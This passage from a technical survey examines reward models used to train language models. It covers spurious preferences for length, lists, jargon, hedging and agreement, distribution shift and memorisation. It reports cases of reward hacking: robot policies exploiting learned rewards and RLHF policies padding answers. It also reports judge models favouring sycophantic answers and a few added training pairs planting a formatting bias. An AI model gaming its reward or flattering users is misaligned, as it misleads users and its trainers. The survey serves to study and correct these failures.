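Both weights shrink by the same factor. At an error rate of 20%, roughly what the self-agreement of ChatGPT users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implies, the weight on accuracy falls from 0.67 to 0.40 and the weight on length from 0.27 to 0.16. Accuracy still counts two and a half times as much as length, so the reward ranks every pair as before. A spurious feature that had zero weight still has zero weight.

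The calculation is exact only for the linearised optimum. Under the full logistic loss, flipped labels no longer follow a Bradley–Terry curve, and the ratio can change. It stays the same in the standard case where differences are normally distributed and the rater weighs features linearly.

When a fraction e of labels is flipped at random, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e while the sampling error stays about the same. A developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs for the same relative precision, or 2.8 times as many when e is 20%. But flips that depend on the responses, such as a tired rater's default to the longer answer, raise the spurious mean.

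### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

A spurious weight does no harm while the spurious feature keeps its usual relation to quality. Trouble starts when that relation changes. Let P be the training distribution of pairs and Q the distribution in deployment, and let J_Q(θ) be the average log-likelihood that weights θ give to the labels under Q. Moya and colleagues compare three sets of weights: θ̂, fitted to n training pairs; θ_train, which unlimited data from P would produce; and θ*_Q, the best weights for Q. The shortfall in deployment then splits in two:

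$$J_Q(\theta^*_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta^*_Q) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

In their bound, the estimation term shrinks at a rate of about 1/√n, apart from a small remainder due to regularisation. The shift term doesn't contain n, so more pairs from P don't change it.

When the causal means are the same in P and Q, the change in the objective is, to first order,

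$$J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_P(\theta_{\text{train}}) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\tilde\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{Q} - \mu_s^{P}\big).$$

In the worked example with a spurious weight of 0.27, suppose the winners' lead on length reverses from 0.3 to −0.3. The objective falls by 0.08, and the average margin between winner and loser drops from 0.35 to 0.19. If the lead disappears instead, the first-order loss is half as large, but length still adds random variation to the scores. A reversal is plausible. Moya and colleagues give the example of a model trained on experts' code, where the correct solutions are verbose, and later used to judge beginners' code, where the wrong solutions are verbose.

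When the spurious correlation reverses, their neural network's accuracy stays at about 25% as the training set grows from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

However, the shift term is an imperfect measure of the damage from spurious features, because it compares the reward with the best predictor of labels under Q, which may itself rely on a spurious feature. In the reversed example, with the cross-moment also changing sign, the best weights are 0.67 for accuracy and −0.27 for length, so a reward that correctly ignored length would still count as suboptimal.

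More data from the same source cannot reduce the "irreducible" part, but data from other sources can. So can constructed data, such as the pairs of equal quality that Moya and colleagues recommend adding to the training set.

### High test accuracy and failed policies

Optimising a policy against a reward is enough to cause a shift, even without new users or topics. Tien, He and colleagues studied this on simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), before most of the work on this question in language models. In each task they knew the true reward and used it to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories. They fitted a small neural network to these preferences, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

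| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failed policy than for the successful one, so a weak optimiser can't explain these failures. In the reaching task, the failed policy scored 45.0 and the successful one scored 3.4.

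The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the training data, joint speed had a slight positive correlation with the true reward, and the learned reward increased slightly with speed. This hardly affects test accuracy while speeds stay within their usual range, but the policy pushed the speed far outside it. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically, although test accuracy rose only a little.

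Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with the feeding task, because the problem was a relevant input in the wrong form, which no list of spurious features would include. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance to the mouth predicted success about as well as the absolute distance. The network learned to use the signed distance, and the robot moved the spoon past the patient's face towards the back of the head.

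Other experiments withheld some relevant information from the learned reward. When the feeding reward couldn't observe the food, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, as the robot spilled the food while bringing the spoon to the mouth. A policy trained on the true reward also couldn't observe the food but succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the fault lay in the learned reward. In the scratching task, more data and bigger networks didn't solve the problem, but adding an input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred greatly improved performance. The network already had all the raw measurements but had failed to combine them.

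Tien and colleagues also added four kinds of noise to the labels, one of which flipped 10% of them at random. They report that test accuracy stayed high while policy performance fell sharply. This seems to conflict with the calculation that random flips do not change the ratio of weights, but that calculation assumes a linear score and plentiful data, and it covers only how the reward ranks pairs. A flexible network fitted to a finite sample can turn noise into spurious reward slopes in regions with little data, and a policy trained on that reward will move into those regions. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to behaviour in these tests, as some models that scored 99.5% led to worse behaviour than models trained on less data that scored 98.5%.

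Language models differ from these robots, and RLHF normally includes a KL penalty. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty for leaving the training distribution, estimated with a second network. The policy exploited that network's errors too, and performance got worse. RLHF computes its penalty directly from the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so it may not fail in this way.

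### What the comparisons would have to be like

The feeding robot failed because its training data contained almost no examples of a spoon behind the head. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe this kind of gap, and several others, as violations of formal assumptions from causal inference. In their framework, the treatment is a prompt x with two responses, y and y′, shown to a rater, and the outcome is the rater's label. L(x; y, y′) is the label a rater would give to a comparison, whether or not they ever see it. A good reward model has to predict the average of L for comparisons that nobody has made.

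This average can be recovered from the data if three assumptions hold. *Consistency* means the recorded label is the one the rater would give to that comparison. *Unconfoundedness* means the comparisons raters receive are independent of how they would judge them. *Positivity* means every possible comparison has some chance of appearing. No dataset of texts can satisfy positivity in practice, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two weaker assumptions. Under *latent sufficiency*, a limited set of features determines the reward, and under *latent positivity*, every combination of those features can occur. A model can then estimate the reward of a new text from the labels of earlier texts with the same features.

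Latent positivity corresponds to the invertibility of Σ in the linear analysis, and both fail when two features always change together. If the features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the data can separate their weights, but the sampling variance of each weight grows. In the simple two-feature case, it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation. This factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that their models lost accuracy when truthfulness and instruction-following became more correlated. They accordingly describe this loss as a statistical problem, which unlimited data would in principle solve.

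The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and data from several environments can sometimes replace them. All of the assumptions can hold even when raters are biased towards long answers.

Unconfoundedness fails easily when people rate answers to their own prompts, as with the medical experts who like jargon. To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness on ordinary requests and others judged harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. An extended version of the dataset adds synthetic labels so that each pair has a label for both objectives. This let them vary how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from 50% of the time (no confounding) to 100% (as in the original data).

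At 100%, their models did well on new pairs of the matching kind but scored below 55% on mismatched pairs, such as when judging which answer to an ordinary request was less harmful. The training data contained no mismatched pairs, so it couldn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the prompt. Accuracy on mismatched pairs rose as the matching loosened. It also depended on the model's design. The simplest version took the rater's objective as an extra input. A version with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective did better. The best version also trained the shared representation so that a second network couldn't predict the rater's objective from it. This helped most when confounding was strong, but even this version failed at 100%.

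All three models were given each rater's objective, which real users don't state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from a user's history or asking people to explain their choices. Asking for explanations looks doubtful, because most of Wu's participants readily justified answers they had rejected a moment before.

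## Which spurious preferences have been measured in reward models?

Researchers have found reward models that favour long answers, lists, bold text, jargon, vague overviews, confident wording and agreement with the user. The effects vary a lot between models, and for length even the direction varies. An older, popular model strongly favours long answers, while several newer ones penalise them in a controlled test.

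### Rewriting one feature at a time

A simple way to look for a spurious preference is to compare a model's average score for responses that have a feature with its average for responses that lack it. But the gap also reflects other differences between the two groups that affect the score. If the negative film reviews in a sample also contain more typos, a model that penalizes only typos will seem to penalize negativity.

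Researchers therefore rewrite a response to magnify one feature and score both versions. If Y(1) is the response with the feature and Y(0) is the same response without it, the quantity of interest is the average effect

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\,\big].$$

Researchers can also show people the same pairs. If the model and people both pick the magnified version 60% of the time, the model has at least not added to people's own tendency to pick it.

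The weak point is the rewriting, which usually changes more than the researchers asked for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote it to start with a consonant and fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Taken at face value, the comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

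Reber and colleagues correct for this by rewriting twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a vowel again, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions therefore correctly shows no effect. As the researchers increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

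The method provably works under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. Fixing typos plausibly meets the first condition. It's much less clear that changes made when rewriting for length do, since a model asked to lengthen an answer will tend to add examples and caveats, and one asked to shorten it will take some out. The second rewrite cancels out the effect of the polish that both versions share, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of content added or removed along with it.

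For several reward models that ranked highly at the time, simple averages estimated much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be "mainly an artifact" of simple averaging.

*BiasReducer* (2026) uses natural responses instead of rewritten ones, which is an advantage. In each of its 1,000 pairs, the longer response is at least 1.3 times as long as the shorter one and has at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. A model that always picked the shorter response would therefore get a perfect score. Choosing pairs whose labels go against the usual trend probably also raises the share of labels that are mistakes.

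### Five features compared with human choices

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison with people in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For the first three, they used 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used 100 questions about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

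GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to magnify the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce it. The last two versions formed the test pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Prolific workers judged all the pairs except those for vagueness, which three of the researchers judged because the questions needed expertise.

The researchers tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a public preference dataset. They also tested the general models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. For each feature, they report *skew*, which is how often a model picks the magnified version, and *miscalibration*, which is how often its pick differs from the human majority.

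The headline results are that models favoured the magnified version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with people in about 40%. The first figure seems to be an average, and the features behind it look very different from each other:

- The reward models picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but so did people.
- They picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, against 33.7% for people.
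- They picked the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, which looks neutral until one sees that people picked it only 20.9% of the time.
- They picked the vaguer answer about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs.
- On sycophancy they were slightly below the human rate of about 50%, whereas the general models used as judges picked the more agreeable answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

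Skew is a better guide to bias here than miscalibration, which also depends on how one-sided the choices are. If models and people each pick the structured answer 89.5% of the time, they will disagree on only 19% of pairs even if their choices are otherwise unrelated, so the observed 12.6% is only a modest improvement. For jargon, unrelated choices at the observed rates would produce 49% disagreement. The actual figure was above 50%, so the reward models' choices were essentially useless for predicting which jargon-heavy answers people would accept.

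The human labels are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement by giving a pair 1 if all three raters agree and two thirds if they split two to one. Random labels would average 75% on this measure, or slightly less if some were ties. The raters averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy. So the majority label for a single pair means very little on these two features, and some of the 40.6% disagreement on sycophancy must come from the raters. The overall rates are more reliable. With 89 usable pairs, the 33.7% figure for length has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it is still well below both 50% and the models' rate.

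Some pairs may also differ in more than the named feature. In the printed example for vagueness, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one uses labelled headings. Since the same models prefer structured answers, part of their apparent preference for vagueness could be a preference for headings. The instructions for the sycophancy rewrites were to validate the user's view without going "over the top", so that test concerns a flattering tone more than agreement with false claims.

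Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data to see where the preferences came from. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They then correlated each feature with choices on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for human choices and +0.36 for those of a strong reward model.

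They read this as models exaggerating small imbalances in their training data. That fits jargon quite well, since it had a lead of about nine points in training (54.4% against 45.6%), while models and people differed by about 27 points in the test. But the training labels came from different raters judging different answers, where jargon may have accompanied real expertise. The human average of −0.12 also combines a strong liking for structure with a clear dislike of jargon, so it doesn't describe people's attitude to any one feature.

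### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate because one can often remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected responses containing bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative opening. They removed the pattern from each response and used seven preference models to compare the two versions, with 200 pairs per pattern.

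Bold text had the most consistent effect. Five of the seven models picked the bold version at least 89% of the time, and a sixth did so 77.5% of the time. The effect of emojis differed in direction between models, with one picking the version with emojis 97% of the time and another only 15%. OffsetBias, a reward model trained on data that was designed to reduce several biases but didn't cover formatting, picked lists 84% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the model it was built from.

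Zhang and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result. This is reasonable for emojis and most bold text, but less so for lists, which can make an answer easier to follow. Users in their Chatbot Arena data also slightly preferred formatting. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the responses they preferred and 31.7% of those they rejected.

A small amount of preference data can teach a reward model to prefer a particular kind of formatting. In one experiment, every response with that formatting was removed from a version of UltraFeedback, and then a small number of pairs were added in which the formatted response was labeled as better than an otherwise identical plain one.

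| Share of added pairs | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so about a hundred examples were enough to move lists from 51% to 71.5%.

The formula for feature weights makes this less surprising. When a feature is unrelated to all others, its weight is (2/β)·μ_s/Σ_ss. Suppose that a fraction f of pairs differ in formatting, by one unit each, and that the formatted response always wins. Then μ_s and Σ_ss both equal f, so f cancels. If training runs long enough, a rare feature gets as much weight as a common one, because the weight depends on how reliably the response with the feature wins. The number of examples mainly affects how much the weight grows in a single pass through the data.

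The same reasoning limits what the experiment shows about ordinary datasets. Zhang and colleagues had deleted all other formatted responses, so no rejected response in the data contained a list. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of rejected responses contain lists, and a hundred extra wins for lists would hardly change their average win rate.

A version of Llama 3 that already used plenty of bold text and lists used more of both after DPO with these reward models, even with the one whose training data had contained neither. The effect was stronger when the policy kept writing new responses for the reward model to label. After 20,000 such pairs, the policy was about as biased as one trained with ordinary DPO on 60,000.

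### Estimating many features at once

Rewriting tests one feature at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, instead used a regression to estimate the effects of 19 features together. GPT-4 Turbo marked each response in HH-RLHF for properties such as harmlessness, helpfulness, eloquence and positive sentiment, and the researchers fitted

$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i,$$

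where t_i(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 otherwise. The constant α_i absorbs whatever the two responses to a prompt have in common. Each β is then the number of points that a feature adds to the score when the other 18 stay the same.

Revel and colleagues applied this regression to a small reward model before and after its training on HH-RLHF. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while the one for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. (Scores after training ranged from −8.5 to 6.2.) In this case, training on human preferences weakened a stylistic preference that the model had picked up from earlier data. However, the regression can only adjust for features on the list, and some of the labels changed when a different model assigned them.

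The trained model still gave the higher score to the rejected response in 26% of pairs, which the paper calls "alignment resistance". This figure overstates the problem because the human labels in this dataset are noisy. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the responses in 73% of pairs. Where the reward model disagreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human only 34% of the time. Many of the apparent failures are probably labelling errors or arbitrary choices between similar responses.

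Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The share of pairs ranked correctly fell by three percentage points. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect, and it was small. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the chosen response became less positive.

### Length, then and now

In 2023, reward models seemed to have learned mostly to prefer longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three preference datasets and found that the longer response was preferred in 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, where people judged answers to open-ended questions; 59.6% in Stack Exchange, where the labels came from upvotes; and 63.1% in RLCD, where the labels were synthetic.

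These imbalances are modest, but the scores of reward models trained on this data correlated strongly with length. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. The WebGPT reward model predicted only 61.5% of human choices, less than six percentage points better than always picking the longer answer.

Reinforcement learning against these models then produced longer outputs. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length and measured how much the score improved within each group. These improvements accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, and longer responses accounted for the rest.

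They also replaced the learned reward with one that looked only at length and peaked at a chosen target. A set of language models acting as judges compared the resulting policies with the model they had started from:

| Dataset | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length reward | Win rate, longest of eight drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
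| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The last column is evidence that the judges weren't simply favoring long answers. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight drafts was longer than the output of the length-trained policy and still did worse. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty forced the policy to lengthen its answers in sensible ways, such as adding description, because padding and repetition would have taken it too far from the original model. The experiment shows that this evaluation couldn't distinguish the learned rewards from a word count, though the rewards may have captured more than length.

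Newer models behave differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three are from the second Skywork series and one is from the Allen Institute for AI, and all four were near the top of RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. The fifth is an older, much weaker model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. The researchers used questions with known answers instead of human raters, so it is clear when a reward model is wrong.

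The length test paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems (about 180 words) with correct ones of similar length (about 170 words), and then with correct ones stretched to about 480 words. The DeBERTa model picked the correct solution 49.5% of the time when it was short and 83.7% when it was long, so its choice depended mostly on length. The other four models got worse by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solution was long. The Allen Institute's model had the largest drop, from 81.2% to 56.2%.

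Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. That seems likely, though the long solutions came from a single rewrite by an 8-billion-parameter model, which may have made them worse in other ways. Few readers want 480 words on a school problem, but a reward model should still rank a correct, tedious answer above a wrong one.

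On the varied prompts of RewardBench2, the scores of one of the same Skywork models correlated positively with length (0.27). The two results are compatible because better answers to varied prompts are often longer for good reasons. But a correction based only on the correlation would have adjusted this model in the wrong direction.

### Hedging, agreement, answer order and style

Fein and colleagues found the other biases in all five models. To test for overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A hedge should lower a correct answer's score only slightly, and not below a wrong answer's. But adding the phrase to correct answers reduced accuracy by 22.6 points on average. On mathematics questions, the best-performing Skywork model ranked the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

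In nearly every test, the models also scored wrong answers lower when they were hedged. The exception was the Allen Institute's model on one set of general-knowledge questions, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound confident whether or not its answers were right.

The sycophancy test added a suggested answer to the user's question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model had ranked correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred the response that agreed with it between 24% and 63% of the time. The Allen Institute's model did so 58% of the time, despite its high general accuracy.

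Deference doesn't explain all of this, though. When the user suggested the *correct* answer, a smaller Skywork model favored it only 84% of the time and the DeBERTa model only 60%, on questions both had got right before. A correct suggestion shouldn't lower accuracy, so some of the switching probably reflects unstable rankings or questions the model had originally got right by luck. The Allen Institute's model favored correct suggestions 99.6% of the time, so deference is the more plausible explanation for its errors.

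Reward models score one response at a time, but their accuracy also depends on the order of the answer options listed in the prompt. The DeBERTa model was more accurate when the correct option came last, while the newer models were generally more accurate when it came first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task. When the options appeared in running text, one Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24 points between first and last place on mathematics, but did not differ on a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

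The evidence on style is weaker. Fein and colleagues used ten language models to measure how probable each of 4,800 responses was under one model compared with the others, as a sign of how much it resembled that model's writing. The average correlation between this measure and the reward was only about 0.1 in absolute terms, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. They describe this as contamination by model-specific style. However, they didn't rewrite anything, and a response that resembles a strong model's writing may well be better. (They were able to reduce the length, hedging and order effects by editing the reward models' internal activations, but not the effects of agreement or style.)

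### Comparing the effects

| Feature | Test | Size of effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Magnify, compare with people | Models 89.5%, people the same | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Jargon | Magnify, compare with people | Models 47.5%, people 20.9% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Length, general questions | Magnify, compare with people | Models 60.1%, people 33.7% | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
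| Length, mathematics | Lengthen the correct answer | Accuracy −7.5 to −25 points in newer models, +34 in DeBERTa | Fein and colleagues |
| Bold text | Remove it | Bold version wins 37.5% to 99% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Emojis | Remove them | Emoji version wins 15% to 97% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Hedging | Add a phrase to the correct answer | Accuracy −9 to −31 points | Fein and colleagues |
| Agreement | Suggest a wrong answer | Model agrees 24% to 63% of the time | Fein and colleagues |
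| Positive tone | Reword the response | Odds of a new error up about 13% | Revel and colleagues |

The win rates and accuracy drops in the table measure different things. A win rate measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong. If a model adds 0.01 to the score of every response with bold text, the bold version will win every comparison between otherwise identical texts, even though almost any real difference in quality would outweigh the bonus. Drops in accuracy are more informative about strength, because a feature lowers accuracy only when it outweighs the model's preference for the correct answer.

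*DynaCF* (2026) measures how much the score gap between two responses changes when a rewrite neutralises the winner's surface features, and whether the winner then loses. Score gaps are hard to compare across models because models use different scales, so Reber and colleagues divide each effect by the spread of the scores. But even a small effect can matter in training if the KL penalty is weak.

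All of these tests also start from a feature someone already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find new ones by generating explanations for a reward model's scores and checking them with rewrites. From 50 pairs scored by one model, it found six candidate biases, more specific than "length" or "confidence". A sample of that size will mostly reveal common biases, but a policy under training can also find rare ones.

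## Do reward models overfit or memorise their training data?

Reward models memorise some of their training pairs, but this explains little of their tendency to give long or well-formatted answers higher scores. More data from the same source would reduce overfitting (the estimation term in the earlier analysis), but it would not remove any bias found throughout that source (the shift term).

### Training with and without a pair

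A confident, correct prediction doesn't prove that a model has memorised a pair, because the pair may simply be easy. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, therefore compare models that trained on a pair with otherwise identical models that didn't. With y⁺ as the preferred response and y⁻ as the other, a pair's *counterfactual memorisation* is

$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-)\mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y^+ \succ y^-)\mid \text{pair held out}\big].$$

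If the models give the winner a 90% chance after training on the pair and 60% without training on it, the result is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. An easy pair with 95% in both cases gets zero, but so does a pair the models get wrong with 30% in both. The researchers therefore also analyse the two probabilities separately.

They trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair appearing in 20 of them. They held out whole raters rather than single pairs, so a model was never trained on other choices by the rater whose held-out pair it was predicting.

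One dataset, PRISM, has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people, and its opening replies come from 21 language models. The other, called COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking raters in India and the United States, and a single Llama model wrote all of its replies.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained small reward models (one billion parameters) with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, here 2% of the total. They deliberately overtrained the models, making three passes through the data so that memorisation would be visible. Accuracy on held-out pairs was best after the first pass, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. A developer who stops after one pass should see less memorisation, but still some, because the training loss dropped sharply when the second pass began, which means the models already predicted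 pairs better after seeing them once. Full training also usually produces more memorisation than LoRA.

A scaled-down check on PRISM with a three-billion-parameter model gave results that correlated strongly with the smaller model's. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. The check provides no direct evidence about reward models above ten billion parameters.

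### What goes with memorisation

The model ended up predicting most pairs well whether or not it had trained on them, and strong memorisation was rare. To find out which pairs needed memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues used automated tools to mark every response for 84 features, such as length, emotion, politeness, compliance with the request and sycophancy. They also included the datasets' own information about raters and replies. They then used a small neural network to predict each term of the formula from the differences between the winning and losing responses, and SHAP, a standard attribution method, to divide each prediction among the features.

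The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation on PRISM and about a third on COMMUNITY. Some of the unexplained variation must be measurement error, since each held-out estimate averages only five models. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution. The numbers aren't probabilities, so only their relative sizes matter.

| Feature group | PRISM, seen pairs | PRISM, unseen pairs | COMMUNITY, seen pairs | COMMUNITY, unseen pairs |
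|---|---|---|---|---|
| How clearly raters preferred the winner | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the reply | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Rater's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusals, disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The claim that reward models waste memorisation on easy pairs is based on the first row. Training on a pair raised the model's confidence a lot when the rater strongly preferred one response, but a strong preference did much less to help the model predict a pair it hadn't seen. Verhoeven and colleagues explain this by the Bradley–Terry loss, which keeps falling as the preferred response's lead in score grows, even if the model already ranks the pair correctly. They think an ideal reward model would instead memorise mainly close, controversial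 pairs.

The finding partly results from the method. For PRISM, the researchers included the rater's margin in the training loss, following the approach used for Llama 2, to train for wider score gaps where preferences are clearer. They didn't do this for COMMUNITY, where they inferred the margin from how much people agreed about the same responses. But when people disagree, the data contain the same pair with opposite labels, and no model can memorise both.

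The proposed ideal is also doubtful, because a model that memorised slight preferences would mostly memorise noise. The ChatGPT users who judged their own comparisons a second time repeated their slight preferences only 58.6% of the time.

**Artefacts of the dataset.** On PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had generated each reply. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, so they must have learned to recognise their styles. Their ranking of the 21 language models closely matched the human ranking (Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was between 0.81 and 0.85). Predictions on unseen pairs suffered most when a reply from a generally weaker language model had won. Favouring replies from generally stronger language models is a reasonable way to guess which reply is better, but it means judging a reply by its source.

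On COMMUNITY, memorisation was high for raters with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave aimed at less educated people, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics. They conclude that the models memorise a trait of these users that comes from how the dataset was built. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that other raters' choices predict this group's poorly. This could also happen if the group had different tastes or chose more randomly. Education and recruitment wave also nearly coincide, so the data can't separate their effects.

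Length and compliance mattered more on unseen pairs than on seen ones. The models predicted new pairs well when the longer or more complex answer had won, and had to memorise the pairs where it had lost. They also predicted that compliant answers would win, and had to memorise the exceptions. In a second analysis, which used features extracted from internal representations of the responses, the winners in strongly memorised PRISM pairs were likewise brief, sometimes a single word.

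Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralisation, but the same pattern would appear in a model that used length exactly as much as it should. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of comparisons, and a model that can measure only length gives it a 60% chance. On unseen pairs, the model gives the winner a 60% chance if it is longer and 40% if it is shorter. If training on a pair raises both figures to 90%, memorisation is 0.3 when the longer answer won and 0.5 when the shorter one did. Showing that a model relies on length too much requires comparing it with people on the same pairs, as the rewriting experiments did.

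The sycophancy result is unexpected. Predictions on unseen pairs got worse when only the winning answer adopted the user's framing without question. A general preference for such answers would have improved those predictions.

### Scores that spread too far

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the cause of overfitting inside the model. A reward model's score is the product of its final layer's weights W and h, the internal (hidden) state at the last token:

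$$r(x,y) = \|W\|\;\|h(x,y)\|\;\cos\psi,$$

where ψ is the angle between the two. In their experiments ‖W‖ stayed near its starting value of 1, so training widened the score gaps by changing the hidden states. The lengths of these states (their norms) spread out as training went on, and their range shifted on unfamiliar text. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread is the main source of what they call over-optimization, meaning that accuracy rises on familiar data but stalls or falls elsewhere. No policy is involved, so in ordinary usage this is overfitting.

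Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss. For a batch B of pairs, with λ setting the strength,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda\Big(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big[r(x_i,y_i^+)+r(x_i,y_i^-)\big]\Big)^2.$$

The paper says that this penalty restrains extreme scores, and that its gradient for each response is proportional to that response's own score. But differentiating the formula gives the same gradient for every response in the batch, proportional to the batch's *average* score, so a batch with scores of +10 and −10 incurs no penalty. The penalty therefore limits shifts in the whole batch's scores but doesn't act directly on the gap between preferred and rejected responses. It did reduce the spread of norms in practice, but the paper's explanation can't be right unless the code differs from the formula.

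Other comparisons support the link between spread and overfitting. A loss that pushed the gaps even wider had lower accuracy than the standard one. Dividing out the norm altogether also did worse, so the norm seems to carry some useful information.

To test generalisation, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback pairs, using another reward model's preferences as the ground truth. They then tested the models on familiar and new prompts, each with answers from familiar and new language models. On new prompts, one standard reward model's rank correlation with the ground truth was 0.705 for answers from familiar language models and 0.587 for answers from new ones. This agrees with the PRISM finding that reward models rely on which model wrote an answer. However, the four new language models were all small, and if their answers were closer in quality than those of the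 original 17, they would be harder to rank, which may explain part of the drop.

The researchers also tried the penalty on an eight-billion-parameter model, using RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers separately. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy split, and the wrong answer does in the hard split.

| Penalty strength λ | Easy | Same style | Hard | Overall |
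|---|---|---|---|---|
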